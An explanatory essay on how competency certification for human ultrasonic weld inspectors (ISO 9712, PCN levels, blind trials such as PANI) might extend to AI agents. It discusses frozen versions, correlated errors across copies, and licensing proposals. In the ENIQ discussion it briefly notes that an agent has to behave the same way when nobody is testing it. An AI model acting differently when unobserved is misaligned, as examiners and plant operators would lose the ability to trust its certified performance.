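# Competency certification for AI agents in safety-critical judgement roles

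## How human inspectors earn a certificate

Non-destructive testing (NDT) means finding flaws in a part without damaging it, for example with ultrasound or X-rays. Builders and operators of pipelines, power stations, railways and aircraft rely on it, and many of the people who do it must hold a certificate. A certificate is an independent body's statement that the holder has shown competence within a stated scope, meaning the tasks, equipment, materials and conditions it covers. This scope is narrow. An inspector can be certified to test pipe welds with ultrasound but not to judge castings.

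Competency certification for AI agents would extend that arrangement to software. An AI agent is an AI model with the instructions, tools and permissions that let it carry out a task. One such agent might read recorded ultrasonic data from steel pipe welds and decide whether to accept each weld, reject it or refer it to a human inspector. People already do this work, and they qualify for it through a long, well-documented process.

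### What the inspector has to judge

At a power station, a technician fixes a motorised carriage to a steel pipe. The carriage moves an ultrasonic probe around a weld while an encoder logs the probe's position. The probe sends pulses of sound into the metal and detects the echoes. Later, an analyst opens the recording and sees an echo near the inner wall, beside the weld. It could come from a crack or from the ridge of metal that a good weld can leave on the inside of a pipe. The analyst compares several views of the data, looks at the raw waveform, perhaps checks the previous inspection, and records a decision.

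The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Inspection/Non Destructive Testing*, describes non-destructive testing (NDT) as measuring a physical effect from which an inspector infers damage. This differs from reading a temperature or pressure because the inspector never measures a crack directly. The inspector can err by failing to report a real flaw (a missed flaw) or by reporting one that is not there (a false call).

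False calls lead to unnecessary repairs and expense, but missed flaws can kill people. On 9 September 2010 a 30-inch gas pipeline ruptured in a residential area of San Bruno, California, and the fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire*, the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the rupture to a seam weld flaw that had been in the pipe since 1956 and had grown to a critical size. The company's programme for checking its pipelines never found the bad section, though nobody had misread an echo.

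Inspectors in France had echoes from cracked pipe welds but may have misread them. In October 2021 the power company EDF reported "indications", signals that may reveal a flaw, in pipe welds at its Civaux 1 reactor. The welds were in the safety injection system, which floods the reactor with borated water in an accident. Laboratory analysis of pipe sections that EDF cut out showed stress corrosion cracks, which form when a susceptible metal is under stress in a corrosive environment. EDF's inspection process was designed to find a different kind of crack, caused by repeated heating and cooling. According to *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022), by the French nuclear regulator ASN, that process may have led inspectors to class signs of stress corrosion as spurious.

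EDF then rechecked old results from all its reactors for dismissed echoes that might have been cracks, and picked six reactors to re-inspect first (ASN, *Stress corrosion phenomenon*, 2022). By February 2024, inspectors had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks deeper than 2 mm (Simon, *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, 2024). Engineers estimate that a crack threatens the pipe when it is around 5 to 7 mm deep. One crack was 23 mm deep, in a type of piping with walls 20 to 25 mm thick.

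Two American cases show more clearly how analysts can misjudge inspection data. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) describes a crack at the Palisades plant, in a tube that passes through the reactor vessel head. The crack grew for 12 years while analysts took its echo for a harmless feature of the tube's shape. They believed that cracks could not start on the inner surface, and they compared each scan only with the most recent one, so they did not notice the growth. At the Shearon Harris plant, analysts working long hours in cramped, noisy conditions missed a 0.26-inch indication in 2012. In both cases, the plant had used a procedure qualified to reveal the flaw, and the flaw was present in the recorded data.

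Research for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that using ultrasound to distinguish a flat flaw, such as a crack, from a rounded one "can be highly subjective based on operator experience". Weld inspection is therefore a safety-critical judgement role, meaning work in which someone interprets uncertain evidence and a wrong decision can injure or kill.

A customer cannot easily check an inspection afterwards because, as HSE warns, neither the component nor the results readily show how good the test was. A clean report from a careless inspector looks much like one from a careful inspector, which is a strong reason to examine inspectors before they do the work.

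### Method, sector and level

The main international standard for certifying human inspectors is ISO 9712:2021, *Non-destructive testing*, now in its fifth edition. It covers ten industrial methods, including ultrasonic, radiographic, magnetic and leak testing, but not medical uses. It sets requirements for third-party schemes, in which neither the inspector's employer nor the customer issues the certificate. ICNDT (2024), the international committee of non-destructive testing societies, counts accredited schemes of this kind in more than 14 European countries and in others, including South Africa, India, Brazil and Canada.

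ISO 9712 lets each national body choose the sectors it will cover and write its own questions and practical examinations. The British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT), for example, runs a scheme called PCN under its *General requirements for qualification and PCN certification of NDT personnel* (current issue December 2025). BINDT issues the certificates, authorises separate qualifying bodies to hold the examinations, and approves other organisations to do the training. Examiners may not examine anyone they have trained in the past two years, and the candidate's employer takes no direct part in the examination.

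Every PCN certificate names a method, a sector and a level. The method is the physical principle, such as ultrasound. The sector is either a type of product (castings, forgings, welds, tubes and pipes, wrought products) or an industry, such as aerospace or railway maintenance, which covers several products.

BINDT limits the scope of certificates for ultrasonic weld inspection even more narrowly. Its ultrasonic appendix, *PCN certification eligibility and examination requirements for persons engaged in non-destructive testing* (2025), puts butt welds, which join two pieces edge to edge, into separate groups for plate and pipe. T-joints, nozzles and the nodes of tubular structures have their own groups, open only to people already certified for plate or pipe. Within the pipe group, BINDT also sorts specimens by diameter and wall thickness.

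Certification requirements also depend on the technique. Phased array testing, in which a probe with many small elements steers the beam electronically, is a common source of recorded data. A person must hold a Level 2 certificate in manual ultrasonic testing and then take ten more days of training to certify in it. A human analyst who qualifies this way has already learned to handle a probe.

The level is the amount of authority that a certificate allows:

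- **Level 1** inspectors work from written instructions under the supervision of someone at Level 2 or 3. They may set up equipment, run the test, record the results, classify them by written criteria and report them. They may not choose the method or technique, and they may not interpret results.
- **Level 2** inspectors choose the technique, define its limits, turn codes and standards into working instructions, and interpret and evaluate what they find. They can also supervise others at Level 1 or 2.
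- **Level 3** inspectors direct the work. They write and validate procedures, decide which methods to use, interpret the codes themselves and may take full responsibility for a test facility. BINDT can also authorise them to run its examinations.

A Level 1 inspector may sort a signal by a written rule, such as a limit on its length. BINDT requires Level 2 for interpretation, which includes deciding whether an echo comes from a crack or from the shape of the weld. An agent that accepts and rejects welds would therefore be doing part of a human Level 2 inspector's job.

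### One candidate's route to Level 2

A candidate who wants to test pipe butt welds with ultrasound, first at Level 1 and then at Level 2, takes a course in product technology before the first NDT course. It covers how manufacturers make parts and where flaws tend to form. Ultrasonic training then takes 8 days for Level 1 and 10 more for Level 2, with each day lasting at least seven hours. BINDT lets candidates study the theory remotely, but they must do the practical training face to face with an instructor. The current edition of the standard raised the Level 1 requirement. In Canada, Natural Resources Canada's *Rules of Implementation* (2024) record an increase from 40 hours to 8 days, or at least 56 hours.

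The supervised work takes far longer. BINDT requires 45 days of experience for Level 1 and a further 135 for Level 2, in the sector the certificate will cover. Canada has the same minimum, which Natural Resources Canada's *Qualifying Work Experience for NDT Certification* also gives as 315 hours and a further 945. A qualified person supervises the candidate, and the employer confirms the record. Because the requirement depends on these records, the Canadian body verifies the claimed experience of a quarter of its applicants.

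Candidates may complete some or all of these days of experience after the examination. Their results stay valid for two years in Britain and five in Canada while they do so. Someone who passes the Level 2 examination early can work under a Level 1 certificate in the meantime if they have completed the Level 1 experience. BINDT also allows candidates to earn up to half the experience on an approved structured programme, where one day can count for as many as five in industry. It allows reductions because the quality of experience varies and people learn faster where the work is concentrated and relevant, which suggests that a count of days is a rough measure of learning.

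The candidate must also pass an eye test every year, either by meeting an ISO vision standard or by reading very small print (Jaeger number 1, or Times Roman at 4.5 points) from at least 30 cm, with or without glasses. A colour test, valid for five years, checks that the candidate can tell apart the colours or shades of grey that the method uses.

The Level 1 examination has three parts: general theory, specific theory and a practical. Level 2 adds a fourth, in which the candidate writes an instruction for someone else to follow. The table gives the examination contents for a first certificate in pipe butt welds, taken from the January 2025 issue of the ultrasonic appendix. BINDT's document list shows a second issue in August 2025.

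| Part of the examination | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General theory | 40 questions, 80 minutes | 40 questions, 80 minutes |
| Specific theory, one sector | 25 questions, 75 minutes | 30 questions, 90 minutes |
| Practical: equipment checks | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Practical: flaws in the pipe or plate metal, and thickness | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Practical: weld specimens | at least two, about an hour each | at least two, about an hour each |
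| Written instruction | none | 60 to 120 minutes |

The general paper covers the principles of ultrasonic testing. Its multiple-choice questions are selected from a central bank in a way that candidates cannot predict. The specific paper covers the sector's product, its codes and the limits on what an inspector may accept, and includes some calculation.

In the practical exam, the candidate first shows that the flaw detector and probe are performing within limits, and draws the spread of the probe's beam. The candidate then searches an unwelded piece of plate or pipe for laminations, which are flat flaws parallel to the surface, and takes five thickness readings from other pieces. BINDT requires the candidate to find every area of lamination on the examiner's record and to measure the thicknesses to within 10%.

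The candidate then tests specimens, which are test pieces or recorded datasets with known flaws. For pipe welds, the candidate tests at least two specimens, one from a pipe 50 to 105 mm across and one from a larger pipe. A Level 1 candidate follows the examiner's instructions, while a Level 2 candidate chooses the technique to suit a given code, runs the test, interprets the signals and reports the results. The examiner marks each report against a master report, the model answer for that specimen.

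Candidates must score at least 70% on every element and every specimen. On the general paper, that means 28 correct answers out of 40. A candidate who scores 65% on the second weld fails, even with full marks in theory and an excellent report on the first weld. The rule guards against certifying someone who knows the physics but cannot read a weld. A specimen mark grades the candidate's report, so a mark of 70% does not mean that the candidate found 70% of the flaws.

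A candidate who fails an element may retake it twice. The first retest normally takes place between 30 days and one year after the original examination, but the minimum wait drops to seven days if the candidate takes extra training in the weak areas. Someone who fails both retests starts again as a new candidate.

Going by the times in the table, the whole Level 2 examination lasts eight or nine hours, while the supervised work adds up to 180 days. Two welds are a small sample of a candidate's judgement, so the scheme seems to rely on the supervised work for much of its assurance. During that work, a supervisor can watch the candidate inspect far more welds than an examiner could include in the examination.

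### Independent and employer-run certification

Some inspectors never sit an independent examination of this kind. Under SNT-TC-1A, a set of recommendations from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, an employer writes its own rules for training and examination and certifies its own staff. Aerospace firms use another standard, EN 4179, which also gives the employer the central role, although in Britain a national aerospace board approves the agencies that hold the examinations. Employers can then examine people on the equipment, parts and procedures they will use, which a general certificate may not fully cover. The weakness is that the firm decides who passes even when it is short of inspectors. PCN keeps the employer out of the examination, and its certificates remain valid when the holder changes jobs. The two approaches are mixed in practice. ICNDT advises employers to add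 their own training and tests wherever a job falls outside an inspector's independent certificate, and it holds the employer responsible for the results under either system.

A PCN certificate lasts at most five years before the holder must renew it. Only the employer can authorise the holder to work, and must do so separately, in writing, for particular tasks.

BINDT wrote these requirements for people, including the photograph and signature that go with the certificate. Some look easy to apply to an AI agent. An examiner could mark an agent's report on a weld against a master report much as before. Other requirements fit badly. An agent that opens data files has no eyesight to test, and it could not handle the one physical specimen that BINDT requires even where recorded datasets replace the rest. The month's wait before a retest gives a person time to study, but an unaltered program would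 be no different after the wait. An agent might also get through as many welds in an afternoon as a person does in the 180 days, with nobody supervising it.

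## How well certified inspectors perform in trials

Researchers check whether certified people can find flaws by running blind trials, in which inspectors search specimens without knowing where the flaws are. A trial in which many people search the same specimens is called a round robin. Such trials have repeatedly shown large differences between people who hold the same certificate.

### The British trials

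In 1997 HSE began the Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry (PANI), partly because inspectors had missed flaws that later caused pressurised plant to fail. Companies put forward 20 operators, who all held a PCN Level 2 certificate in ultrasonic testing and averaged 15 years in NDT. Harry Bainbridge and Bernard McGrath reported the results in a 2001 conference paper, *Non-destructive testing*.

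The organisers made five steel specimens: two nozzles, a T-joint, a vessel weld and a section of pipe with a bend. They put in 25 flaws, 20 of which could be found only with ultrasound. Operators had to work with awkward access, as they would on site, but without the noise and dirt. Afterwards the organisers cut the specimens open to measure each flaw.

Sixteen operators inspected enough of the specimens for a fair comparison. The best three each found 14 of the 20 flaws (70%), the worst found 6 (30%), and the average was about 56%. They made few false calls. The shape of the part strongly affected detection. On the vessel weld, which has a simple shape, 20 operators looking for three flaws missed only once in 60 chances. On the harder shapes, echoes from the part itself could mask a flaw or be mistaken for one, and three flaws were each found by only one operator.

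Operators also measured flaws poorly. The line of best fit through their results gives a height of about 4.6 mm for a flaw 8 mm high, an error that could turn a rejection into an acceptance.

The sixth specimen was a steam boiler that had been taken out of service because of cracking. Eighteen operators inspected the weld around its furnace tube, and 11 reported a flaw near the bottom, where the organisers later found cracking up to 2 mm deep. Two could not interpret the echoes and reported nothing. Three gave reports that closely matched the weld's actual condition. One of them knew this type of boiler well, but the three did not otherwise stand out in age, experience or qualifications.

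PANI was in some respects a harsh test of the certificate. Only eight operators held certificates for all four weld shapes (plate, pipe, nozzle and node), so some of the others probably inspected shapes they were not certified for. One nozzle had a thinner wall than the inspection standard allowed for. EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), a review of inspector trials by the US power industry's research institute, notes that two flaws gave echoes too weak for the procedure to require a report. But most of the flaws were close to or above the size that the American code for pipe inspection allows, so an inspector could not dismiss them as trivial.

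The second PANI trial used 30 operators in three groups of ten. One group followed a standard procedure, one followed an improved procedure, and one had extra training. Overall, the operators found about half the flaws, and individual scores ranged from 30% to 80%. John Thompson, whose account of the results EPRI reprints, pointed out that the organisers should have tested the same ten people under all three conditions. Because each group had different people, a gain from training is hard to distinguish from a difference in skill.

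In the third project, reported in HSE's *Programme for the assessment of NDT in industry. PANI 3*, researchers studied how operators reach decisions and compared their ultrasonic performance with their scores on ability tests and personality scales. The researchers also examined how companies organise the work.

### The same recording, different answers

In PANI each operator held the probe, so a miss could come from poor scanning or poor interpretation. *Virtual round robin* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and Jessen-Juhler, 2021) describes a newer kind of trial without scanning, in which 12 inspectors analysed identical ultrasonic data files. This is close to the work of an agent that reads recorded weld data.

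The inspectors still differed widely. The researchers estimated the crack size that each inspector would find at least 90% of the time, at 95% confidence. This size ranged from 1.2 mm for the best inspector to 7.0 mm for the worst. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to inspection strategy. Some inspectors also tended to miss big cracks, and the researchers could not explain why. One file contained no flaws, but none of the 12 inspectors recognised it as clean.

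Inspectors in a trial have good reason to expect flaws, whereas most welds in service are sound. A trial may therefore overstate how often inspectors make false calls at work, and perhaps also how alert they are to real flaws.

In its discussion of earlier studies, *Operator performance in non destructive testing*, published by Sweden's radiation safety authority (Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten), also places much of the problem in assessing indications rather than detecting them. An agent that interprets indications would be taking over the part of the job where people often go wrong.

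Shared files also allow a direct comparison between people and software. In *Virtual round robin 2*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and Siljama (2023) compared inspectors' results on welds between different metals with those of a machine-learning model. They had not tuned the model for the exercise and warned against treating its results as a measure of what machine learning can do.

### Weak examinations

One explanation for the spread is that people can pass the certificate examination without being able to do the harder work. The US nuclear industry tested this by giving certified inspectors a further blind test. Between 1985 and 1987, 182 candidates took a course and test that used pipe sections with stress corrosion cracks from working reactors. Nearly all were already certified at Level 2 or 3, yet only 19% to 34% passed the detection test at the first attempt, according to a paper that EPRI reprints.

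The oil industry has had similar results. The American Petroleum Institute gives each candidate four specimens. To pass, a candidate must find about 80% of the flaws and clear about 80% of the sound sections. Candidates passed 136 of 295 examinations.

Many people who have passed such a test fail when they take it again. US inspectors must requalify every three years to look for stress corrosion cracks in stainless steel pipe. The table gives results from 2011 to 2014, reported by Cumblidge and D'Agostino of the NRC in *Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*.

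| Test | Passed at first attempt | Passed within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual inspection, first qualification | 41 of 65 (63%) | 82% |
| Manual inspection, requalification | 63 of 110 (57%) | 83% |
| Recorded data, first qualification | 14 of 17 (82%) | 82% |
| Recorded data, requalification | 12 of 24 (50%) | 79% |

More people should have passed the second test if the first had screened out the weak inspectors. Cumblidge and D'Agostino argue that most candidates were fairly competent to begin with and that chance decided many of the results. Someone who finds 74% of flaws has only an even chance of passing a test that requires 8 out of 10. They estimate from the pass rates that inspectors who pass find at least 75% to 85% of flaws in laboratory conditions. They had no figures for false calls, which cause some of the failures.

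On this reading, a failed retest is poor evidence that an inspector's earlier work was bad, and a short examination is an imprecise measure of competence. PCN's Level 2 practical can include as few as two welds. A lucky pass on two welds would be no better evidence of an AI agent's competence than of a person's.

The evidence that a long period of supervised work makes up for a short examination is also weak. Among 32 candidates for one US nuclear test, researchers found no positive relationship between years of experience and performance. EPRI suggests this is because inspectors rarely meet real flaws at work and rarely learn whether their decisions were right. The candidates were already working inspectors, so the finding is weak evidence about a beginner's first 180 days.

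### Conditions in the field

Inspectors may also perform worse at work than under examination. Inspectors at the Diablo Canyon plant, like those at Shearon Harris, missed flaws that their procedure could detect, according to Cumblidge's *NRC Interest in Human Factors in Nondestructive Examinations* (2014). Nobody can measure this gap directly because, as Cumblidge and D'Agostino explain, the true state of welds in a working plant is unknown and there are too few flaws for reliable statistics.

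An international study, the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC), tested six inspectors in laboratory conditions and in simulated power station conditions. All six were certified at Level 2 or a national equivalent. They first worked eight-hour days in a quiet laboratory, inspecting steel plates that lay flat. They then worked 12-hour days in a mobile laboratory at 25 to 27°C, with recorded power station noise and the plates standing upright.

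Detection rates in this part of PISC ranged from 67% to 96%, well above PANI's, but Bainbridge and McGrath note that the specimen was easier. It was a thick block with a simple weld, and the flaws were upright cracks 10 to 15 mm deep.

The researchers could not explain the effect of field conditions because they changed the hours, heat, noise and position of the plates all at once. Pond, Donohoo and Harris (1998), in *An Evaluation of Human Factors Research for Ultrasonic Inservice Inspection*, also thought the simulated plant was too comfortable. Research on vigilance suggests that performance starts to fall at around 30 to 33°C, and real inspectors often work in such heat while wearing protective clothing. Pond et al. concluded from the wider literature that management and relations with colleagues may affect inspectors more, and more reliably, than heat or noise.

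In one small comparison, analysts detected flaws at almost the same rate in the field as in a test. Twelve analysts read data from 818 steam generator tubes under test conditions, and two others examined the same tubes as field work. They used eddy current testing, which detects flaws through their effect on electric currents in the metal. In both settings, detection rates depended heavily on signal strength. EPRI calls the study limited, and it had only two field analysts, but it suggests that the gap between test and field performance may be smaller for people who read recorded data than for those who move around pipes with a probe.

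Poor equipment can also look like poor judgement. In a US Air Force study, seven inspectors used fluorescent dye to look for flaws in the same titanium panels, and their detection rates ranged from 18% to 50%. But four of the seven rates reappear, almost unchanged, in a separate table where detection rises with the brightness of the ultraviolet lamp. Lamp brightness may therefore explain some of the apparent difference between inspectors.

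Heat, noise and 12-hour shifts would not impair an agent's performance, but bad input would. If the probe loses contact with the pipe or the technician leaves a gap in the scan, the recording may not show a crack that is there. The agent's performance would also depend on decisions by the plant's managers, such as which earlier scans it receives for comparison and how much time a human reviewer has for the welds it refers.

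### One person on different days

An inspector's performance may vary from day to day. Bainbridge and McGrath list lapses of concentration, fatigue and poor motivation among the reasons why operators missed flaws, especially short ones. But there is little direct evidence of how much any one person varies. In one study cited by Pond and colleagues, inspectors believed that tiredness had affected their work, but the researchers found no difference between morning and afternoon sessions. Day-to-day variation could explain the US retest results, but so could a run of difficult specimens.

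Practice seems to matter over longer periods. In three paired comparisons from the Air Force study, inspectors who did the job most days found 76%, 50% and 81% of flaws, while those who filled in occasionally found 60%, 30% and 59%. Each comparison was between different people, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

Although AI models do not get tired or out of practice, they can give different answers to the same file because many generate their output partly at random. An examiner can easily measure this variation by running the file a hundred times. This would not work with a person, who would soon recognise the weld.

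Consistency can also make a second inspection less useful. Thompson observed that a second inspection finds more flaws, partly because two people do not necessarily miss the same ones. If two inspectors each find half the flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they will find three-quarters. Two copies of one agent are likely to miss the same flaws, so the second copy would add much less.

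### Certification as a floor

These results don't prove that certification fails, because PANI had no uncertified group and few studies compare certified inspectors with uncertified ones. An untrained person might have found far fewer than 56% of the flaws.

The nearest thing to a comparison comes from preparations for inspecting Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Bainbridge and McGrath compare measured flaw heights with true ones, using a slope on which 1 is ideal. The slope was 0.85 for operators certified for that work and 0.42 for all operators. Because the certified group included only people who had passed, these figures show that the process could identify better operators but cannot show that it improved anyone's performance.

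Defenders of certification reply that a general certificate sets only a minimum and that employers must add their own tests, as ICNDT advises. The PANI results support that advice. Bainbridge and McGrath warn buyers not to assume that a general procedure and a general qualification will provide the reliability they need. They recommend practice on relevant specimens, procedures written for the part being inspected and, for complex shapes, several independent inspections.

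The reply is fair about what a certificate guarantees, but the minimum looks low. The weakest PANI operator had a valid Level 2 certificate and found 6 of 20 flaws, and a buyer could not have learned this from the certificate.

Job-specific testing can set a much higher minimum. In US tests, candidates used automated equipment to look for cracks just beneath the inner lining of reactor vessels. Every candidate, including those who failed, found every crack of 6.35 mm or more, according to a 2001 paper that EPRI reprints. The industry no longer tested the person alone but qualified a particular combination of procedure, equipment and people.

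## Deciding what is certified and who answers for its work

In the US nuclear tests, each pass or fail applied to a particular combination of procedure, equipment and people. Anyone designing a certificate for an AI agent also has to decide what it covers before writing the examination. The certificate could treat the agent as if it were an inspector, as a software product, or as one part of a larger inspection system. This choice determines how widely one examination result applies and affects whom a regulator can take action against when an accepted weld fails.

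### A person, a product or a system

To run PCN, BINDT has to meet ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. Inspectors keep their certificates when they change jobs, on the assumption that their skill stays with them whatever equipment the new employer owns.

Under British pressure equipment regulations, which implement an EU directive, a recognised third party such as BINDT has to approve the people who test permanent joints in the two highest-hazard categories of equipment. A software certificate, however demanding, would not make a weld-reading agent approved personnel, even though the agent would do part of a Level 2 inspector's job and an examiner could mark its reports. An approved human would still have to take responsibility for those tests.

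Personnel certification relies on the holder's skill carrying over to other equipment and employers, but an agent given another scanner's files and another company's instructions may inspect better or worse than it did when it passed. A personnel certificate also has a single holder, whereas a company could start a thousand copies of an agent overnight.

Product certification can easily cover many copies of one design. ISO/IEC 17065 sets the rules for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Typically the certifier tests samples, checks how the manufacturer controls production, and issues a certificate covering every unit made to that design. This suits software better than steel products because copies of a program are exact. But a product certificate only shows that the product meets a specification, and it is hard to write a specification for telling a shallow crack from the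 ridge inside a good weld. A certifier could check an agent's file handling, security and record-keeping and still know little about its judgement.

The European nuclear industry has a broader method. ENIQ, its network for inspection and qualification, treats a non-destructive testing system as a combination of procedure, equipment and personnel. Under ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), a qualification body assesses the system using a technical justification and practical trials. The justification is a written case that draws on physics, modelling, laboratory work and field experience. The trials use test pieces with deliberate flaws. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Nobody can afford enough test pieces to represent every possible flaw, so the justification has to explain why success on a few flaws would extend to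 the rest.

The method covers personnel, procedure and equipment, but ENIQ recommends qualifying the personnel separately so that an assessor can tell where a weakness lies. A procedure's certificate can then remain valid until something changes, while a person's expires after an agreed time.

An agent falls on both sides of that division. It runs like equipment, contains much of the procedure, and does the interpreting that ENIQ expects of qualified people. ENIQ considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if its decision steps are not described in full, because the results could then depend too heavily on one expert's experience. This requirement seems to rule an agent out, since nobody can write out the steps by which a neural network decides that an echo is a crack.

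ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) addresses this by relying less on physical reasoning and more on test evidence than it would for a conventional system. This seems reasonable, since written steps matter mainly because they make an inspection reproducible, and a fixed program can be reproducible even if no one can explain how it works. But in a conventional qualification, assessors can use a few worst-case flaws to represent many easier ones because they know from the physics which flaws are hard to detect. ENIQ warns that they may have to choose different worst cases for a machine-learning system, and they may not know in advance which those are.

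For the weld-reading agent, the system approach is still the best of the three. It tests performance on flaws, as the inspectors' examination does, and the result applies to a specified setup of equipment and people.

### Why the model alone is the wrong unit

Certifying the underlying AI model once and letting each company build on it would be cheaper, but it would not cover the instructions and data handling that also affect an agent's judgements. Suppose one inspection company instructs its agent to refer every echo it cannot explain to a human, and a second uses the same model but adds that referrals should stay below 5%. The second agent will accept or reject some welds that the first would have referred. A file converter that drops the raw waveform would remove evidence that a human analyst would check. An agent that receives only the most recent scan for comparison would be as badly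 placed as the Palisades analysts were to notice a crack growing over 12 years.

Medical researchers have had the same difficulty. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* describes a trial of general-purpose models on retinal images. The researchers warn that the models would probably perform worse in a clinic, where operators may be less expert. The equivalent in weld inspection is a technician who lets the probe lose contact with the pipe.

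Alon Bergman, a health economist, wants the US government to license clinical AI. He told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that a review of the model is at the wrong level because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". For example, he said, hospitals learned from the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system, that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in their own patients.

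The human partner also affects the results, sometimes for the worse. Medical Economics describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the pair did better still, but when the AI was better, adding a person to check its work made the results significantly worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Most of these tasks were not inspections, and a weld inspector who sees only referred cases has a different job from a doctor who reviews every answer. But the findings undermine the common assumption that a human check can only add safety. If a certifier tests the agent by itself and the plant then adds a reviewer who can overrule it, the certificate does not cover the system the plant is using.

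ENIQ takes a similar position on inspection. It considers four ways to use machine learning, from a second check on a finished human analysis to fully autonomous analysis, and concludes that all four need qualification. Even a second check needs it, because it can influence the analyst whose work it is supposed to check independently.

A certificate for the weld-reading agent should therefore identify its model, instructions and tools, the path by which data reaches it, and its arrangements for referral. It may have to list several models, because what a user regards as one agent is often an ensemble of instances running on different models, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026). If the agent hands a noisy recording to a smaller model for cleaning, for example, the certificate should list that model too. It does not need to name the human reviewer, whose competence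 a PCN certificate can cover, but it should state what the reviewer must be qualified to do and what information they receive.

### Freezing the version

That description is useful only while it remains true. ENIQ addresses this with a frozen version, an AI system whose model, instructions and tools are fixed and identified, so that the plant uses the same system the examiner tested. Once developers have fully commissioned and frozen a machine-learning system, ENIQ allows assessors to treat it like any other software package, with a version number and controlled revisions.

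ENIQ leaves continuous learning outside the scope of its guidance, which people often describe as a ban, but it also sketches a way to accommodate it. The qualified system, M1, stays frozen and does the inspections while a second system, M2, learns from the new data. Inspectors may not use M2's results until M2 qualifies as the next revision.

ENIQ had in mind networks trained on labelled inspection data. An agent built on a large language model has more that can change, so its developer would have to fix the settings that control randomness, the version of each tool, and the rule for selecting earlier scans. Memory is a particular problem because an agent that keeps notes on the welds it has read changes slightly every day, even if nobody updates the software. The simplest remedy is to clear the notes after each weld, but the agent then loses any useful experience they held.

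Many suppliers also rent out their models over the internet, so they could alter a model without changing its name. An inspection company would need a contract that guarantees a fixed version. If it holds its own copy of the model, it can check the files against a cryptographic hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character.

Freezing an agent prevents it from changing after examiners test it. ENIQ expects a machine-learning system to perform the same in the inspection as it did in qualification, which depends on the inputs being similar and on the agent behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. But a frozen agent also keeps its known faults until someone qualifies a replacement.

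### One error in every copy

A certificate for a frozen version would cover every identical copy. This makes a thorough examination affordable, since one set of tests can serve hundreds of plants, but any weakness the tests miss will be present at every plant.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that if firms deploy copies of the same agent, the copies' mistakes will be correlated and so will not cancel out across the economy. They compare this to the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share values in 15 minutes.

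Correlated errors in weld inspection can make the number of missed cracks vary far more without changing the average. Suppose 1,000 plants each have one dangerous crack of the same type, and each plant's reader has a 10% chance of missing it. If the readers are independent, they will miss about 100 cracks in total, and nearly always between 80 and 120. If the readers are all copies that either recognise this type of crack or don't, the average is still 100, but the actual total is either zero or 1,000.

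Real copies would fall somewhere between independence and complete correlation, because no two recordings are the same. For n readers who each miss with probability p, and whose misses have a correlation r, the standard deviation of the number missed is the square root of np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]. In this example it is about 9.5 with no correlation and 300 with complete correlation. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 95, ten times the figure for independent readers. An examination that reports only the average detection rate would not reveal this difference, because the average is the same in every case.

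Human inspectors can also make the same mistakes as one another. In the first PANI trial, three flaws were each found by only one operator. EDF's inspection process may have led inspectors at several reactors to dismiss the same kind of crack. A weakness in an agent can spread further and faster, reaching a thousand plants within a week of a software release.

Errors can be corrected just as quickly. When EDF realised what its inspectors might have dismissed, it had to recheck old results from its whole fleet. A company that discovered a blind spot in an agent could run a repaired version over every stored recording in days, if it had kept the recordings and knew which version had read each one. A certification scheme should therefore require a register of where each version is in use and a record of which version made each decision. It should also not count a check by a second copy of the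 same agent as an independent inspection. A plant that wants two opinions needs a person, or a model whose developer used different training data and methods. Even then, someone should measure how often the two miss the same flaws.

### Proposals to license agents like professionals

Several writers would go beyond qualifying a system and license AI much as governments license doctors or lawyers. Law professor Jane Bambauer made an early version of this argument for medical AI. The Regulatory Review reports that Bambauer proposed applying human professionals' legal duties of competence, confidentiality, warning people of danger, and avoiding conflicts of interest. Such conflicts could also arise in weld inspection, where the company that builds an agent might also sell repairs.

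Hadfield and Koh extend the idea to the whole economy. They suggest that agents working in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure management may need a "digital analog of occupational licensing", which would require specialised training for the field. Their suggestion takes up a few sentences in a survey of open questions, and they do not say whether public or private bodies should issue the licences.

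The most developed scheme comes from medicine. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) proposes licensing general AI models much as clinicians are licensed. Its starting point is that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, while a general model can interpret a scan, suggest a dose and counsel a patient. In the outline published by Penn LDI, such a model would take national board examinations and then serve a supervised "residency" in accredited centres. Its licence would list its approved functions, the patients it may deal with and its degree of autonomy, and each hospital would decide which functions to allow locally. The developer would rerun updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board could put the system on probation, demand changes or revoke the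 licence.

This resembles the inspectors' system of examination, supervised work, limited scope and separate authorisation by the employer. Bressman and colleagues also tie liability to autonomy. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable under a restricted licence or for higher-risk functions. Developers would become liable as autonomy increased, for example in lower-risk functions. A weld-reading agent would fit this scheme poorly because it would combine high autonomy with high risk.

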